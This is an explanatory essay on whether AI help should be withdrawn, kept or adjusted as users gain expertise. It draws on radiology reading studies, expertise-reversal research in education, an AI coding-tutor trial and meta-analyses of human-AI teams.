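# Should AI assistance shrink as the user's expertise grows?

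## What it means for help to shrink with skill

A common view, older than AI and familiar to teachers, is that people should get less help with a task as they improve. A beginner would get plenty, an experienced worker little, and an expert perhaps none. AI has made this a practical question for designers because the same assistant now serves people at every level of skill, in hospitals, software firms and offices.

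Suppose a trainee and a consultant (in Britain, a senior specialist) read the same mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. AI software has already laid a heatmap over the image, with coloured patches on the regions the software rates as suspicious. Should both of them see the patches?

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft from the British professional body, sets a general standard that the AI analysis should be ready before a human reader starts on the image. It makes an exception for trainees. The College wants hospitals to be able to hide the AI's marks during a trainee's first read and reveal them afterwards, for learning and feedback. This is close to the opposite of help that shrinks with skill, which would mean showing the marks to trainees and not to consultants.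 The reason for the exception is anchoring bias, the influence that the first answer a person sees has on their own judgement. The College also favours marks on a separate layer that can be switched on and off, because nobody can "unsee" marks that the software has burned into the picture.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a real version of the case from a hospital in Singapore. Four consultants and 13 residents (trainees) read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read them first without AI, then a month later in a new order with AI heatmaps and risk scores. Junior residents caught 56.9% of the cancers without AI and 61.6% with it, senior residents 55.4% and 64.1%, and consultants 68.5% and 70.5%. The consultants' gain could be due to chance. The reading with AI always came second, so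 practice may account for some of the gains. Still, on these numbers, trainees should see the AI's marks, yet the College would at first hide the marks from them.

### Three goals

The College and the Singapore figures do not really contradict each other, because they concern different goals. The Singapore readings measured how well the radiologist and the marks do together on today's scan, which is nearly all that matters to the woman having it.

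The College is concerned with how well the trainee will later read without help. The Singapore study could not measure that, because it had no later session without the marks. A paper by Wu, Gaube and colleagues (2026), summarised in *Radiology Training Faces an AI Skills Shift*, distinguishes two ways of ending up without the skill. An experienced radiologist who rarely reads alone may lose it (deskilling), while a trainee who leans on AI from the start may never build it, which they call never-skilling. They give two reasons to care even in a profession that uses AI every day. Hospitals have different tools, so radiologists must be able to work with and without them, and somebody has to notice when the AI fails.

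Unassisted performance is not always worth protecting, though. Roy Pea, an education researcher at Stanford, pointed out that people cannot do many computer-based activities without the computer, so it makes little sense to ask how well they would do alone. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) calls such permanent support "distributed intelligence" and distinguishes it from the temporary support a teacher gives. Few people worry that accountants have got worse at long division, and much of the debate is about whether people will come to see reading mammograms the same way.

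The remaining goal is safety when either the person or the machine errs. This differs from average performance because an aid can raise the average while making particular mistakes worse. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 paper on finding collapsed lungs, reports that junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and can be harmed most by wrong ones. The emergency medicine specialists in the study also gained a good deal from the AI on subtle cases, so experience alone did not keep them from missing things. The harm from wrong alerts comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, says that aviation researchers described this bias before medical researchers encountered it.

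These goals can conflict on a single scan. Hiding the marks from the trainee may build skill, but it may also lead to a missed cancer. If a consultant reads the scan again afterwards, they can catch the trainee's miss before it affects the patient, so the hospital can accept the risk of hiding the marks. The consultant may have no one checking their own reading, so on safety grounds the more skilled reader could have the stronger claim to help.

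### Four kinds of assistance

The word "help" covers several things that a machine can contribute, and less of one is not much like less of another.

| Kind | What the machine contributes | Everyday example | What less of it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Shows a person how to do the task, with worked steps or hints | A cooking app that walks a beginner through a sauce | Fewer steps and hints, until the cook works alone |
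| Advice | Proposes an answer that the person may accept or reject | A satnav's suggested route | Suggestions on fewer trips, or only on request |
| Control | Carries out part of the task itself | Cruise control holding a car's speed | The driver works the pedals again |
| Check | Reviews a judgement or output that already exists | A spelling checker underlining a typed word | Fewer warnings, or none |

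Removing guidance from a recipe takes away only instructions that a good cook had stopped reading. Teachers call it fading when they withdraw guidance gradually as a learner shows competence. But when a system controls part of a task, withdrawing that help gives the person more to do, however skilled they are. For example, a driver who switches off cruise control has to manage the car's speed.

When a system gives less advice, much depends on which cases go without it. A designer might have the system abstain (give no advice) where the AI is unsure, where the person is strong, or where the stakes are low. These are three different policies, even if each produces the same number of suggestions. Checks pose a different problem, because people who seldom err will find that most warnings are false alarms and will want them removed, but the rare correct warning may be the only thing that stops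 a mistake from taking effect.

The kind of help can also change while the software stays the same. A heatmap is advice if the radiologist sees it before forming a view, and a check if it appears after they have committed to a reading. If a trainee then uses it to study what they missed, it also serves partly as guidance. The College's proposal therefore turns advice into a check by changing the order of events, without reducing the amount of help the trainee gets. Wu and colleagues recommend the same order for junior trainees, who would make their own assessment first where feasible and then use the AI as a second reader.

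### Who counts as an expert

An "expert" may have either of two kinds of skill. Domain skill is how well a person does the task without help. Skill with the tool is knowing what the AI is good at, where it fails and when to overrule it. A person can have much more of one than the other, as the consultants in Singapore did. They had specialist accreditation in radiology, but none of the study's readers had ever used AI to read mammograms, in a trial or in the clinic, so the consultants were beginners at using its heatmaps. A rule that set the amount of help by years in the job would not account for their inexperience with AI.

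An invented example shows how much tool skill can matter when domain skill stays the same. Suppose a consultant and an AI each sort 100 scans into "cancer" and "no cancer". The consultant alone gets 10 wrong and the AI alone gets 7 wrong, including 3 scans that both get wrong. They therefore disagree on 11 scans, with the AI right on 7 of them and the consultant on 4. A consultant who always sides with the AI makes 7 errors, and one who always ignores it makes 10. A consultant who always knows which of them to believe makes only 3, while one who always believes the wrong one makes 14.

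Some radiology teachers have already turned to this second skill. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* lists nine items for the curriculum, all about knowing when to trust an answer and none about finding cancer. They include disagreeing with the AI aloud, with reasons, in front of colleagues. The danger in such a list is that a person with little domain skill has little basis for overruling the AI. Wu and colleagues want programmes to teach both skills, keep the core skills independent of any particular product, and compare trainees' performance with and without AI.

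Expertise also depends on the task and on the AI it is compared with. In Singapore, Goh and colleagues also scored the AI on its own, using a measure on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking every cancer above every healthy scan. The AI got 0.93 and the consultants 0.90, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those readings date from 2023. By late 2026, AI beats specialists on some tasks. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) reported that a general-purpose model found a larger share of the internal errors in the text of radiology reports than radiologists did, and worked almost ten times faster. A radiologist can therefore be the expert when reading an image but weaker than the AI when proofreading the report an hour later.

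The results of such comparisons depend on how expert the human participants are. Microsoft's diagnostic system, which has one model play a panel of five doctors, reached the right diagnosis in about 83% of 304 difficult published cases, against about 36% for physicians who could look things up, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report. The physicians were generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). This is good evidence that a generalist facing a rare disease can benefit from the system, but it doesn't show how a specialist in that disease would have done.

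The idea of shrinking help comes from settings where the helper knew more than the learner and the learner eventually caught up. If the AI stays ahead, a person can improve for years and still benefit from its answers.

### Origins

The idea has two roots, both from 1976. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) described how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid, and introduced the word "scaffolding" for support that lets a learner do what would be "beyond his unassisted efforts". The word "fading" seems to have come later, in 1989, but Pea, who had been a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory, argued that removing support was part of the idea from the start, since a parent who kept helping a child who could already manage alone would look strange. Also in 1976, engineers at the University of Illinois were working for NASA on computers that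 would share decisions with a pilot. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) reported that pilot and computer together would do better if the computer adapted to the current state of the aircraft, the pilot and itself. This was the beginning of adaptive automation, in which the machine changes how much control it has. Scaffolding follows a learner's skill as it grows, whereas adaptive automation follows conditions that can change within minutes and may have nothing to do with skill. During the 1990s, educational psychologists around John Sweller in Australia found that instruction which helps beginners can lose its benefit, or do harm, for people who know more, and in 2003 they named this the expertise reversal effect. From late 2022, ChatGPT and its successors made a general assistant widely available. One product could now supply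 all four kinds of assistance to both novices and specialists, often with no information about which of them was using it.

### The positions and the disputes

There are four main answers to the question of how much help a skilled person should get:

- **Withdraw it.** The assistant should give less help as the user's domain skill grows, much as a tutor does.
- **Keep it on.** Experts should have as much help as beginners or more, since they are the best placed to use it well and to notice when it is wrong.
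- **Adjust it to the moment.** Help should rise and fall with the workload, the difficulty of the case or the AI's own confidence, whoever the user is.
- **Let the user choose.** The person doing the work should set the level, an arrangement that engineers call adaptable automation.

People who hold these positions disagree over four questions of fact and judgement:

1. Do skilled people perform worse with AI help than they do alone?
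2. Does constant help wear away the skill of people who already have it, or stop beginners from acquiring it?
3. Can anyone measure expertise reliably enough, task by task, to decide who gets help?
4. Should a safety check ever switch off because the person it covers is an expert?

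## The case for withdrawing help as skill grows

Educational psychologists have made the fullest case for withdrawing help as skill grows. They argue that an explanation a person no longer needs still takes up attention, so the person learns less than they would have without it. John Sweller and Slava Kalyuga, at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, developed most of the theory.

In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI. They recommend that AI agents give students less support as their competence grows, since constant support may leave students unable to cope alone. The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so the case depends on older research into how people learn.

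### Why an unneeded explanation costs attention

The argument starts from working memory, where people hold and combine whatever they are thinking about, and which has room for only a few new items. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and it stores knowledge in organised chunks that psychologists call schemas. A schema takes up one place in working memory however much it contains. For example, someone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100 finds 25 × 25 × 4 much easier to do in their head, as Kalyuga points out in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (2018).

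Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, in *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*, give the example of the equation x − 3 = 2. A child new to algebra has to think at once about each symbol and how it relates to the others, while an adult who has solved hundreds of such equations sees one familiar thing. Element interactivity is the number of items a person must consider together, and it depends on the person as well as the equation. A task with low element interactivity can still be difficult. Learning the symbols for all the chemical elements is hard, but a student can learn Cu for copper without thinking about H for hydrogen, so the load on working memory at any moment is small.

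A novice solving a problem has to search for the answer by trying moves, judging whether each one helped and remembering which have failed. This search fills working memory and leaves little room for learning the method. A worked example, which sets out the solution step by step, removes the search. But someone who knows the method doesn't need to search, because they can recall the whole solution as one chunk. If a teacher makes them study the worked example anyway, they have to compare it with the solution they remember, which takes attention they could have used for practice.

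On this account, guidance stands in for knowledge the learner does not yet have. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, a review of the research, Kalyuga (2007) concludes that people with intermediate skill should get guidance on what is new to them and none on what they already know. Kalyuga adds that redundant guidance does harm especially when people cannot ignore it. This matters for software because a user can close a help panel more easily than an apprentice can skip part of a lesson.

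### Apprentices before and after practice

Kalyuga, Sweller and their colleague Paul Chandler tested the theory on technical apprentices. They trained beginners for several weeks on narrow tasks until they were fairly skilled, and compared teaching methods at the start and again after the training. Kalyuga's review gives the results as effect sizes, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.5 medium. In the table, positive numbers mean that the apprentices with more guidance did better on the test, and negative numbers mean the opposite.

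| What the researchers compared | At first | After training | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with explanatory text inside it, against the diagram alone (fault-finding test) | +1.89 (17 people) | −0.88 (30 people) | Reverses |
| Worked examples against problem solving (writing programs for relay circuits) | +0.90 (24) | +0.23 (24) | Fades |
| Worked examples against problem solving (writing equations for relay circuits) | −0.26 (24) | −0.75 (24) | Favours problem solving, increasingly |
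| Worked examples against free exploration (writing equations for relay circuits) | +0.69 (17) | −0.33 (17) | Reverses |

In the wiring study, beginners learned best with the explanations inside the diagram. After more training, the apprentices who saw only the diagram scored higher and rated the material easier to follow. In the relay-program experiment, worked examples started with a large advantage and ended with a small one, but nothing in the result suggests that they harmed the skilled apprentices. In the third comparison, worked examples never helped, perhaps because the apprentices already had some familiarity with the task when the study began.

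Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller use "ordinal interaction" for a benefit that shrinks or disappears as expertise grows, and "disordinal interaction" for one that turns into a disadvantage. They expect a reversal to be more likely when the gap in expertise is large. Only a reversal gives an assistant's designers a reason to take help away, because explanations that merely stop being useful to skilled people waste just a little space on the screen.

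These experiments are too small to show which pattern is usual. If 24 apprentices are split into two equal groups, an effect size has a margin of error of about 0.8 either way, so it would be hard to tell a true value of +0.23 from one of −0.3. Summaries of the research sometimes disagree too. Nückles and colleagues studied university students who kept learning journals, some with prompts suggesting what to write about. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller list this as a study in which the advantage of the prompts reversed by the end of term. Kalyuga's 2018 article reports that the two groups learned equally well in the second half of the term, which would mean the advantage faded rather than reversed.

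Most of the "experts" in this research are students or apprentices with some practice. Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler came closer to real expertise by comparing Shakespeare specialists with novices. Some readers got extracts from the plays with a modern translation and interpretation after each line, and others got a version without notes between the lines. The notes between the lines helped the novices but hindered the specialists. The specialists reported more mental effort with these notes, apparently because they could not help checking each one against their own reading.

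The difficulty of the task also matters. Kalyuga describes a study by Lee and colleagues in which schoolchildren used a simulation to learn how the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas are related. Adding pictures, such as a burner for temperature, helped children who knew little science. Children who knew more did better without the pictures when the simulation covered only two of the quantities at a time, but the pictures helped them too when it covered all three together.

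In a geometry experiment by Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, even beginners sometimes did better with less help. They learned simple formulas better by producing them than by reading them, although they still needed worked examples to learn how to use the formulas in problems. Students who knew more did better by producing the answers themselves on both tasks. So the theory supports giving less help when the task is easy for the person, whatever their rank. An assistant that gave a senior engineer less help with everything, including a programming language they had never used, would be misapplying the theory.

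### Sixty studies together

*A cornerstone of adaptivity*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, statistically pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 earlier studies with 5,924 participants. According to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers from Learning and the Brain, students with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support than with a little (effect size 0.505), while students with more prior knowledge learned more with less support (−0.428).

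If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner who gets a lot of support would outscore about 69% of beginners who get little, while the average advanced student who gets little support would outscore about 67% of advanced students who get a lot. The pooled result therefore shows that the benefit of support reverses with expertise rather than just fading, and it is the best evidence that guidance can hurt people who know more.

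The effect for beginners is somewhat larger, which matters to designers when the software cannot tell beginners from more skilled users. If the two figures carried over to a training product that had to give everyone either a lot of support or a little, a lot would be the better choice as long as at least 46% of the users were beginners. Withdrawing help is certain to improve results only when the system can identify which users to withdraw it from.

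The effect grew with students' age and was strongest in higher education, though few studies had looked at primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities, which is a reason for caution about AI writing assistants. Learning and the Brain adds that both "prior knowledge" and "support" vary by degree, so a teacher cannot use the averages to decide where to draw the line between a beginner and an advanced student.

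A newer experiment fits the theory less well. In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied 113 American undergraduates learning to write logical proofs with a computer tutor. Between ordinary problems, the tutor could show two kinds of example. In a guided example, students used hints to fill in the missing reasons in a proof. In a buggy example, which was more demanding, they had to find and correct planted errors.

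The tutor picked the kind of practice at random for one group. For another, it used a running estimate of each student's mastery to give guided examples to those who were behind and buggy examples to those who were ahead. For a third, it followed a policy that machine learning had derived from earlier students' records to produce high scores in little time. Both adaptive groups scored about 72 out of 100 on the final test, compared with 66 for the random group.

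The advantage did not differ significantly between students who started with more knowledge and those who started with less. Among the stronger students, only those under the machine-learned policy clearly beat the random group. That policy used guided examples 60% of the time and buggy ones only 4% of the time. If skilled students always did best with less guidance, the policy should have held them back. But the stronger students were only the upper half of one class using the tutor for the first time, so many may still have been beginners by the theory's standards. The scores also rewarded speed, which might favour guided practice.

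### Attention or motivation

Another explanation for why skilled people do worse with more guidance is that they find it discouraging. According to self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, people work best when they feel competent, connected to others and in charge of what they do. Learning and the Brain explains that support can make a beginner feel competent and close to the teacher but make an advanced student feel controlled. The study of learning journals offers some evidence for this. In the second half of term, students who still received prompts were less motivated and put in less effort than students without them. A group whose prompts were phased out according to each student's performance did better than a group whose prompts stayed.

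Some evidence also points to a third explanation. McNamara and colleagues gave readers a science text with or without added explanations. Readers who knew the subject did better on the harder questions after reading the sparse version, and the researchers thought this was because these readers had to work to fill the gaps. On questions about what the text stated, everyone did better with the fuller version, so an advanced reader who wants the facts is apparently better off with the explanations.

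Kalyuga replies that motivation can contribute to the effect without replacing the main explanation, because overload also lowers a learner's motivation, which makes the effect stronger. In several of the experiments, skilled learners rated the version without explanations as less demanding, as the theory predicts. These ratings cannot settle the matter, because self-reports cannot separate the effort that a subject requires from the effort that poor presentation adds, as Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*.

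The three explanations lead to different designs. If redundant text takes up attention, the assistant should hide it from people who don't need it, and it matters little who decides to hide it. If the problem is a loss of control, an assistant that silently withdraws help could be as irritating as one that never stops explaining. If people learn by filling gaps, the assistant should leave gaps even when people would rather it didn't. The existing experiments mostly compare more guidance with less, which does little to separate the explanations because all three predict that less will sometimes work better.

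### How a tutor can decide when to step back

Someone who accepts the theory still has to decide how much to tell a learner at a given moment. Researchers on tutoring call this the assistance dilemma. Telling too much lets the learner finish the task without learning anything, and telling too little leaves the learner stuck, frustrated and likely to give up. Reviews of the dilemma advise always ending a series of hints with the answer, so that nobody stays stuck.

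The simplest way to reduce help is to follow a fixed schedule, but the best schedule can depend on how much the student already knows. In a doctoral study that Kalyuga's review describes, Reisslein taught electrical circuits to first-year engineering students with worked examples, removing the solution steps one by one from the end. The fast version removed a step with every new example, and the slow version with every second one. Students who knew little did much better with the slow version (an effect size of 1.30), and students who knew more did better with the fast one (0.47).

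A tutor can instead respond to what the learner does. Under the contingent shift rule, a tutor should give more help after the learner fails and less after the learner succeeds. The tutor does not need to judge the learner's overall expertise. The rule comes from research on human tutoring that Wood, Bruner and Ross began by studying children building a pyramid. Some computer tutors followed versions of it long before chatbots existed. QUADRATIC, for instance, gave a less specific hint after a correct move and a more specific one when the learner asked again.

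The rule assumes that the tutor can see whether the learner has succeeded. A human tutor asks a question and hears the answer, but a person typing to a chatbot may ignore the question, fix the program without comment or change the subject. Hou and colleagues designed CoMeT, an AI tutor that helps people write short Python programs, to deal with this. They separate how much of the work the tutor does from how much the learner has to decide, though the two usually go together. CoMeT may write all of the code, but only after it has asked the learner to make the decisions on which the code depends.

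The designers first divide each task into decision points. One of the tasks is a bus-fare calculator, and its instructions leave some matters open, such as whether a ticket bought at exactly 9:00 counts as peak or off-peak. Suppose that a learner asks CoMeT to write the program without having settled this. The tutor goes through the following steps:

1. It names the decision and points to where the answer lies. For example, it might quote the sentence about peak hours and ask what should happen at 9:00.
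2. If the learner doesn't use that help, it asks again with a specific hint that narrows the question, perhaps by asking whether the peak period includes its last minute.
3. If that fails too, it works through a smaller problem with the same structure, such as whether a shop that closes at 6:00 will serve a customer who arrives at 6:00, and asks the learner to apply the reasoning to the bus fare.
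4. After three failed attempts, it makes this one decision itself, says which way it has gone and why, and writes the code accordingly. The remaining decisions stay with the learner.

Hou and colleagues give a rule for the tutor's position *r* on the ladder. When the learner uses the help, *r* returns to 1, so the tutor starts from the first step on whatever comes next. When the tutor gives help and the learner does not use it, *r* increases by 1. Otherwise *r* stays the same, so a plain factual question gets a plain answer and does not move the tutor up the ladder. The tutor also keeps a list of the decisions the learner has settled and never asks about those again. Asking for help and demanding the finished code count towards the same total, so a learner cannot get back to the first step by rephrasing the request.

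Because of the list, a skilled programmer who states every decision in the first message would get few or no questions. CoMeT can therefore give different people different amounts of help without estimating their skill.

### The CoMeT trial

Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with two other tutors that ran on the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One answered every question and wrote whatever the learner asked for. The other only asked questions, and gave way only if the learner said they were giving up or had been through a set number of rounds. CoMeT gave way under the same conditions. The 131 adults in the analysis ranged from people who had never used Python to one with more than five years' experience. Each did three tasks, the bus-fare calculator, a pizza order and a staff roster, with a different tutor each time.

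| | Tutor that answers | Tutor that only asks | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the tutor gave up the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to write something | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work into the learner's workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Effort that learners reported (1 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
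| How complex learners found the task (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.36 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

Learners reported about as much effort with CoMeT as with the tutor that only asked, and more than with the tutor that answered. Their frustration with CoMeT fell between the two, and was highest with the tutor that only asked. They found the task about equally complex with all three. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that a tutor can do a large share of the work and still leave the thinking to the learner.

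CoMeT's 6.1% is not directly comparable with the figure for the tutor that answers, because the researchers counted different events. For the tutor that answers, they counted sessions in which it produced a complete program. For the other two, they counted sessions in which the emergency exit opened. CoMeT wrote about as many complete programs into the chat as the tutor that answers, 0.89 per session against 0.84. The low figure therefore shows only that CoMeT seldom abandoned its questions.

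The records also show how hard it is to know when to step back. CoMeT moved back to the first step 551 times, and the researchers examined 515 of these cases. The learner had answered the tutor's question in only 282 of them. In many of the others, the learner had pasted in a corrected plan or program, and in some the learner had only said that everything was fine. The researchers checked how often the tutor later had to make the decision for the learner, to see whether stepping back had been a mistake.

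The length and depth of the learner's reply mattered little. The tutor later had to step in on 20% of the open decisions after a bare assurance that all was well, and on 30% after a full explanation. The figure was 65% when the learner had written about a different decision, although that rests on only 20 cases. Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor should check whether the reply is about the right decision. CoMeT had instead used clues such as the length of the message.

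Fading is meant to build skill, but the trial cannot show that learners gained more skill from CoMeT, because it compared demand, load and frustration and did not test learners later without the tutor. Everyone took part in a single sitting, and the analysis covers only those of the 162 starters who finished all three tasks. Hou and colleagues say the next step is to use CoMeT throughout a course and then test students without it. Another reason for caution is that earlier classroom research found that support closely matched to the learner improved achievement only when teachers gave it infrequently.

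### From lessons to work

The experiments on expertise reversal measure what people learn from a lesson. The apprentices with redundant text in their diagrams did worse on a later test, but nobody tested whether having the text would have made them worse at repairing a real machine. At work, the quality of the repair is usually what matters. Redundant text might distract people from a job as it does from a lesson, but the meta-analysis's figure of −0.428 doesn't measure how much, or whether the work would suffer.

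The support in those studies also differed from what an AI assistant often provides. Learners received guidance in the form of worked steps, hints, diagrams and explanatory notes, whereas a person who asks an assistant for a contract or a piece of code usually gets a finished answer. Evidence that beginners learn well from a lot of guidance therefore does not show that they learn well from finished answers, and some studies have found that students do worse after an AI is taken away. For experts, a finished answer can save an hour of typing, which an explanatory note in a lesson could not do.

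The theory depends on the guidance duplicating what the expert knows. A well-made lesson does this because it is correct, but an AI's answer may differ from the expert's. The invented consultant from earlier reads 100 scans with an AI and disagrees with it on 11. On the other 89, the AI's answer is redundant in exactly Kalyuga's sense, and comparing it with one's own judgement takes attention and changes nothing. But the consultant cannot know in advance which 11 comparisons will be useful. The Shakespeare specialists also used attention to check every note, and they had less to gain, since a specialist's own reading of a line is at least as good as a note for students.

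In this research, Kalyuga explains, "expertise" means fluency in one kind of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. The 2018 article distinguishes this from professional expertise. According to the article, the effect may not fully reverse in many practical situations, especially when the gap between novices and experts is not wide, and experts usually outperform novices whichever method a teacher uses. A critic could conclude that the findings have little to do with radiologists or senior programmers.

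Kalyuga offers a reasonable defense of the theory, arguing that professionals are usually also experts in the routine tasks of their field, because nobody becomes a professional without mastering those first. If so, the finding should apply to the routine parts of their work. An assistant that explains every line of a simple function to an experienced programmer is giving them the equivalent of notes between the lines of *Hamlet*. This seems right, and it is a good reason to cut explanations on familiar tasks, but not much of a reason to withhold a draft or a second opinion, neither of which the experiments tested.

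Hou and colleagues apply the idea differently, by letting the assistant do as much of the work as the person wants, as long as the person still makes the decisions. On that view, a skilled user could get plenty of help without losing anything that matters. This works best when there are few important decisions and the designers can list them in advance, as they did for the bus fares. Most office work does not come with such a list, though a capable model could probably draft one.

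Any of these designs needs a way to tell when the person has learned enough. Woollaston and colleagues call this the "fading" problem and say that an AI agent must be able to distinguish finishing a task from mastering it. This becomes harder as the assistant gives more help, because the finished work shows what the person and the assistant can do together. To find out what the person can do alone, the assistant would sometimes have to stop helping, even when the person would rather it didn't.

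## The case for keeping help on for experts, or giving them more

When the result matters more than what a person could do alone, there are three arguments for keeping AI help on even for experts. Experts can spot the AI's mistakes, so they can safely delegate more than novices can. AI now does some tasks better than experts do, so they can still benefit from it. Experts also make careless mistakes, some of which an assistant that stays on would catch.

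All three arguments assume that AI helps experts at all, and the research is mixed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) sort earlier studies by how AI changes the gap between experienced and inexperienced workers. In some studies of customer support, consulting and coding, AI was a leveler that helped less experienced people more. In others it was an amplifier that helped experienced people more. In a third group it was an inhibitor that made experts slower or their work worse, as in the trials of software developers by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

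Only inhibition is a reason to take help away from experts. Suppose AI raises a novice's score from 50 to 70 and an expert's from 85 to 90. The gap between them narrows, but the expert still does better with AI than without it. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that the same tool can level people who are short of time and amplify experts who have plenty of it.

### Catching the machine's mistakes

*From More to Better* (2026), a paper on data science and digital experiments, argues that statistical and subject knowledge helps people specify an AI agent's task and recognise errors in the analysis. Without that knowledge, an analyst can use AI to produce a database query that runs without errors and not realise that the result is misleading.

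Suppose an agent gets 10 of every 100 analyses wrong, and an expert catches 8 of those while a novice catches 2. Then 2 bad analyses get past the expert and 8 get past the novice. A firm that can tolerate 2 bad analyses per 100 but not 8 should let the expert delegate everything, and let the novice delegate only what somebody else will check.

If a better agent gets only 1 analysis in 100 wrong, uncaught errors fall to 0.2 per 100 analyses for the expert and 0.8 for the novice. The expert still lets through a quarter as many errors, but the novice's rate is now low enough for a lot of work. The case for giving experts more freedom than novices therefore gets weaker as AI gets more reliable, except where a single error is very harmful. This assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to catch as the old ones, and they may well be harder.

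Ma and colleagues observed 20 professionals at a large technology company doing the same task with the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked them to think aloud. The participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, five of each. The researchers classed eight as experts in data science and 12 as novices, based on the participants' own ratings of their experience and confidence.

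The task came from a real hiring test, which the company had given candidates several days to complete. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so the participants had to invent a stand-in for that information.

The researchers knew that an agent left to itself would cause label leakage here. For example, it might mark everyone with very few meetings as a leaver, and then train a model to predict leavers from their number of meetings. The model would only relearn the agent's own rule, so its measured accuracy would be 90% or more, but it would be useless for predicting who will actually leave.

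| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted the task straight into the agent | 3 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gave the agent substantive criticism when reviewing its work | 4 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Ended with a full working analysis and example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for the validity of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 51% | 22% |
| Had label leakage, among those who trained a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

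Ma and colleagues report that half of the experts explored the data, broke the task into parts, chose the method themselves and criticised what came back. Novices more often let the agent make the decisions and skimmed the result. One novice, a designer, sent the agent only two messages, both mostly copied from the instructions. The finished notebook (a document that combines code, results and commentary) had everything the task asked for, but the designer could not explain how the model worked.

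The novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average, while the experts' were somewhat more valid. Across all 20 people, those who made more of the decisions themselves finished less but understood more. The 30-minute limit probably exaggerates this, since anyone who stopped to look at the data had less time to finish.

The study gives much weaker support to the idea that experts catch errors. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 had label leakage, and none of their 11 creators noticed. Only two participants showed they had spotted or avoided the problem. Both were expert data scientists, as the argument predicts, but four of the six experts who trained a model made the mistake. If one more had, the experts' leakage rate would have been higher than the novices'.

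Ma and colleagues say their findings suggest hypotheses to test in larger studies. They studied 20 people from one company using one agent on one task, and nobody independently measured the participants' expertise. A stronger agent might have avoided the trap without help. The study is better evidence of how experts and novices differ in the way they work than of how much safer experts are.

### Better or worse than the AI

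Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

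One of the pooled studies shows the pattern. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI at telling apart images of birds. They scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, which was less than the AI scored alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to believe the AI. This would explain why the crowdworkers could spot the AI's mistakes about birds but not about hotels. If they are right, that is a good argument for giving help to skilled people. But "skilled" here only means better than the AI, and the crowdworkers were not bird experts. A world-class specialist who is worse than the AI would have the same trouble spotting its mistakes as the crowdworkers had with the hotel reviews.

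The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse overall than the better of the person or the AI alone, but later work has made this less clear. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the AI in their analysis was also not generative, so it gave people a label or a score rather than a page of text or code.

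In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find studies, extract their results and update the totals as new papers appear. Its first published run covered 420 papers, almost none of them from the earlier analysis. The averages were similar to the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35).

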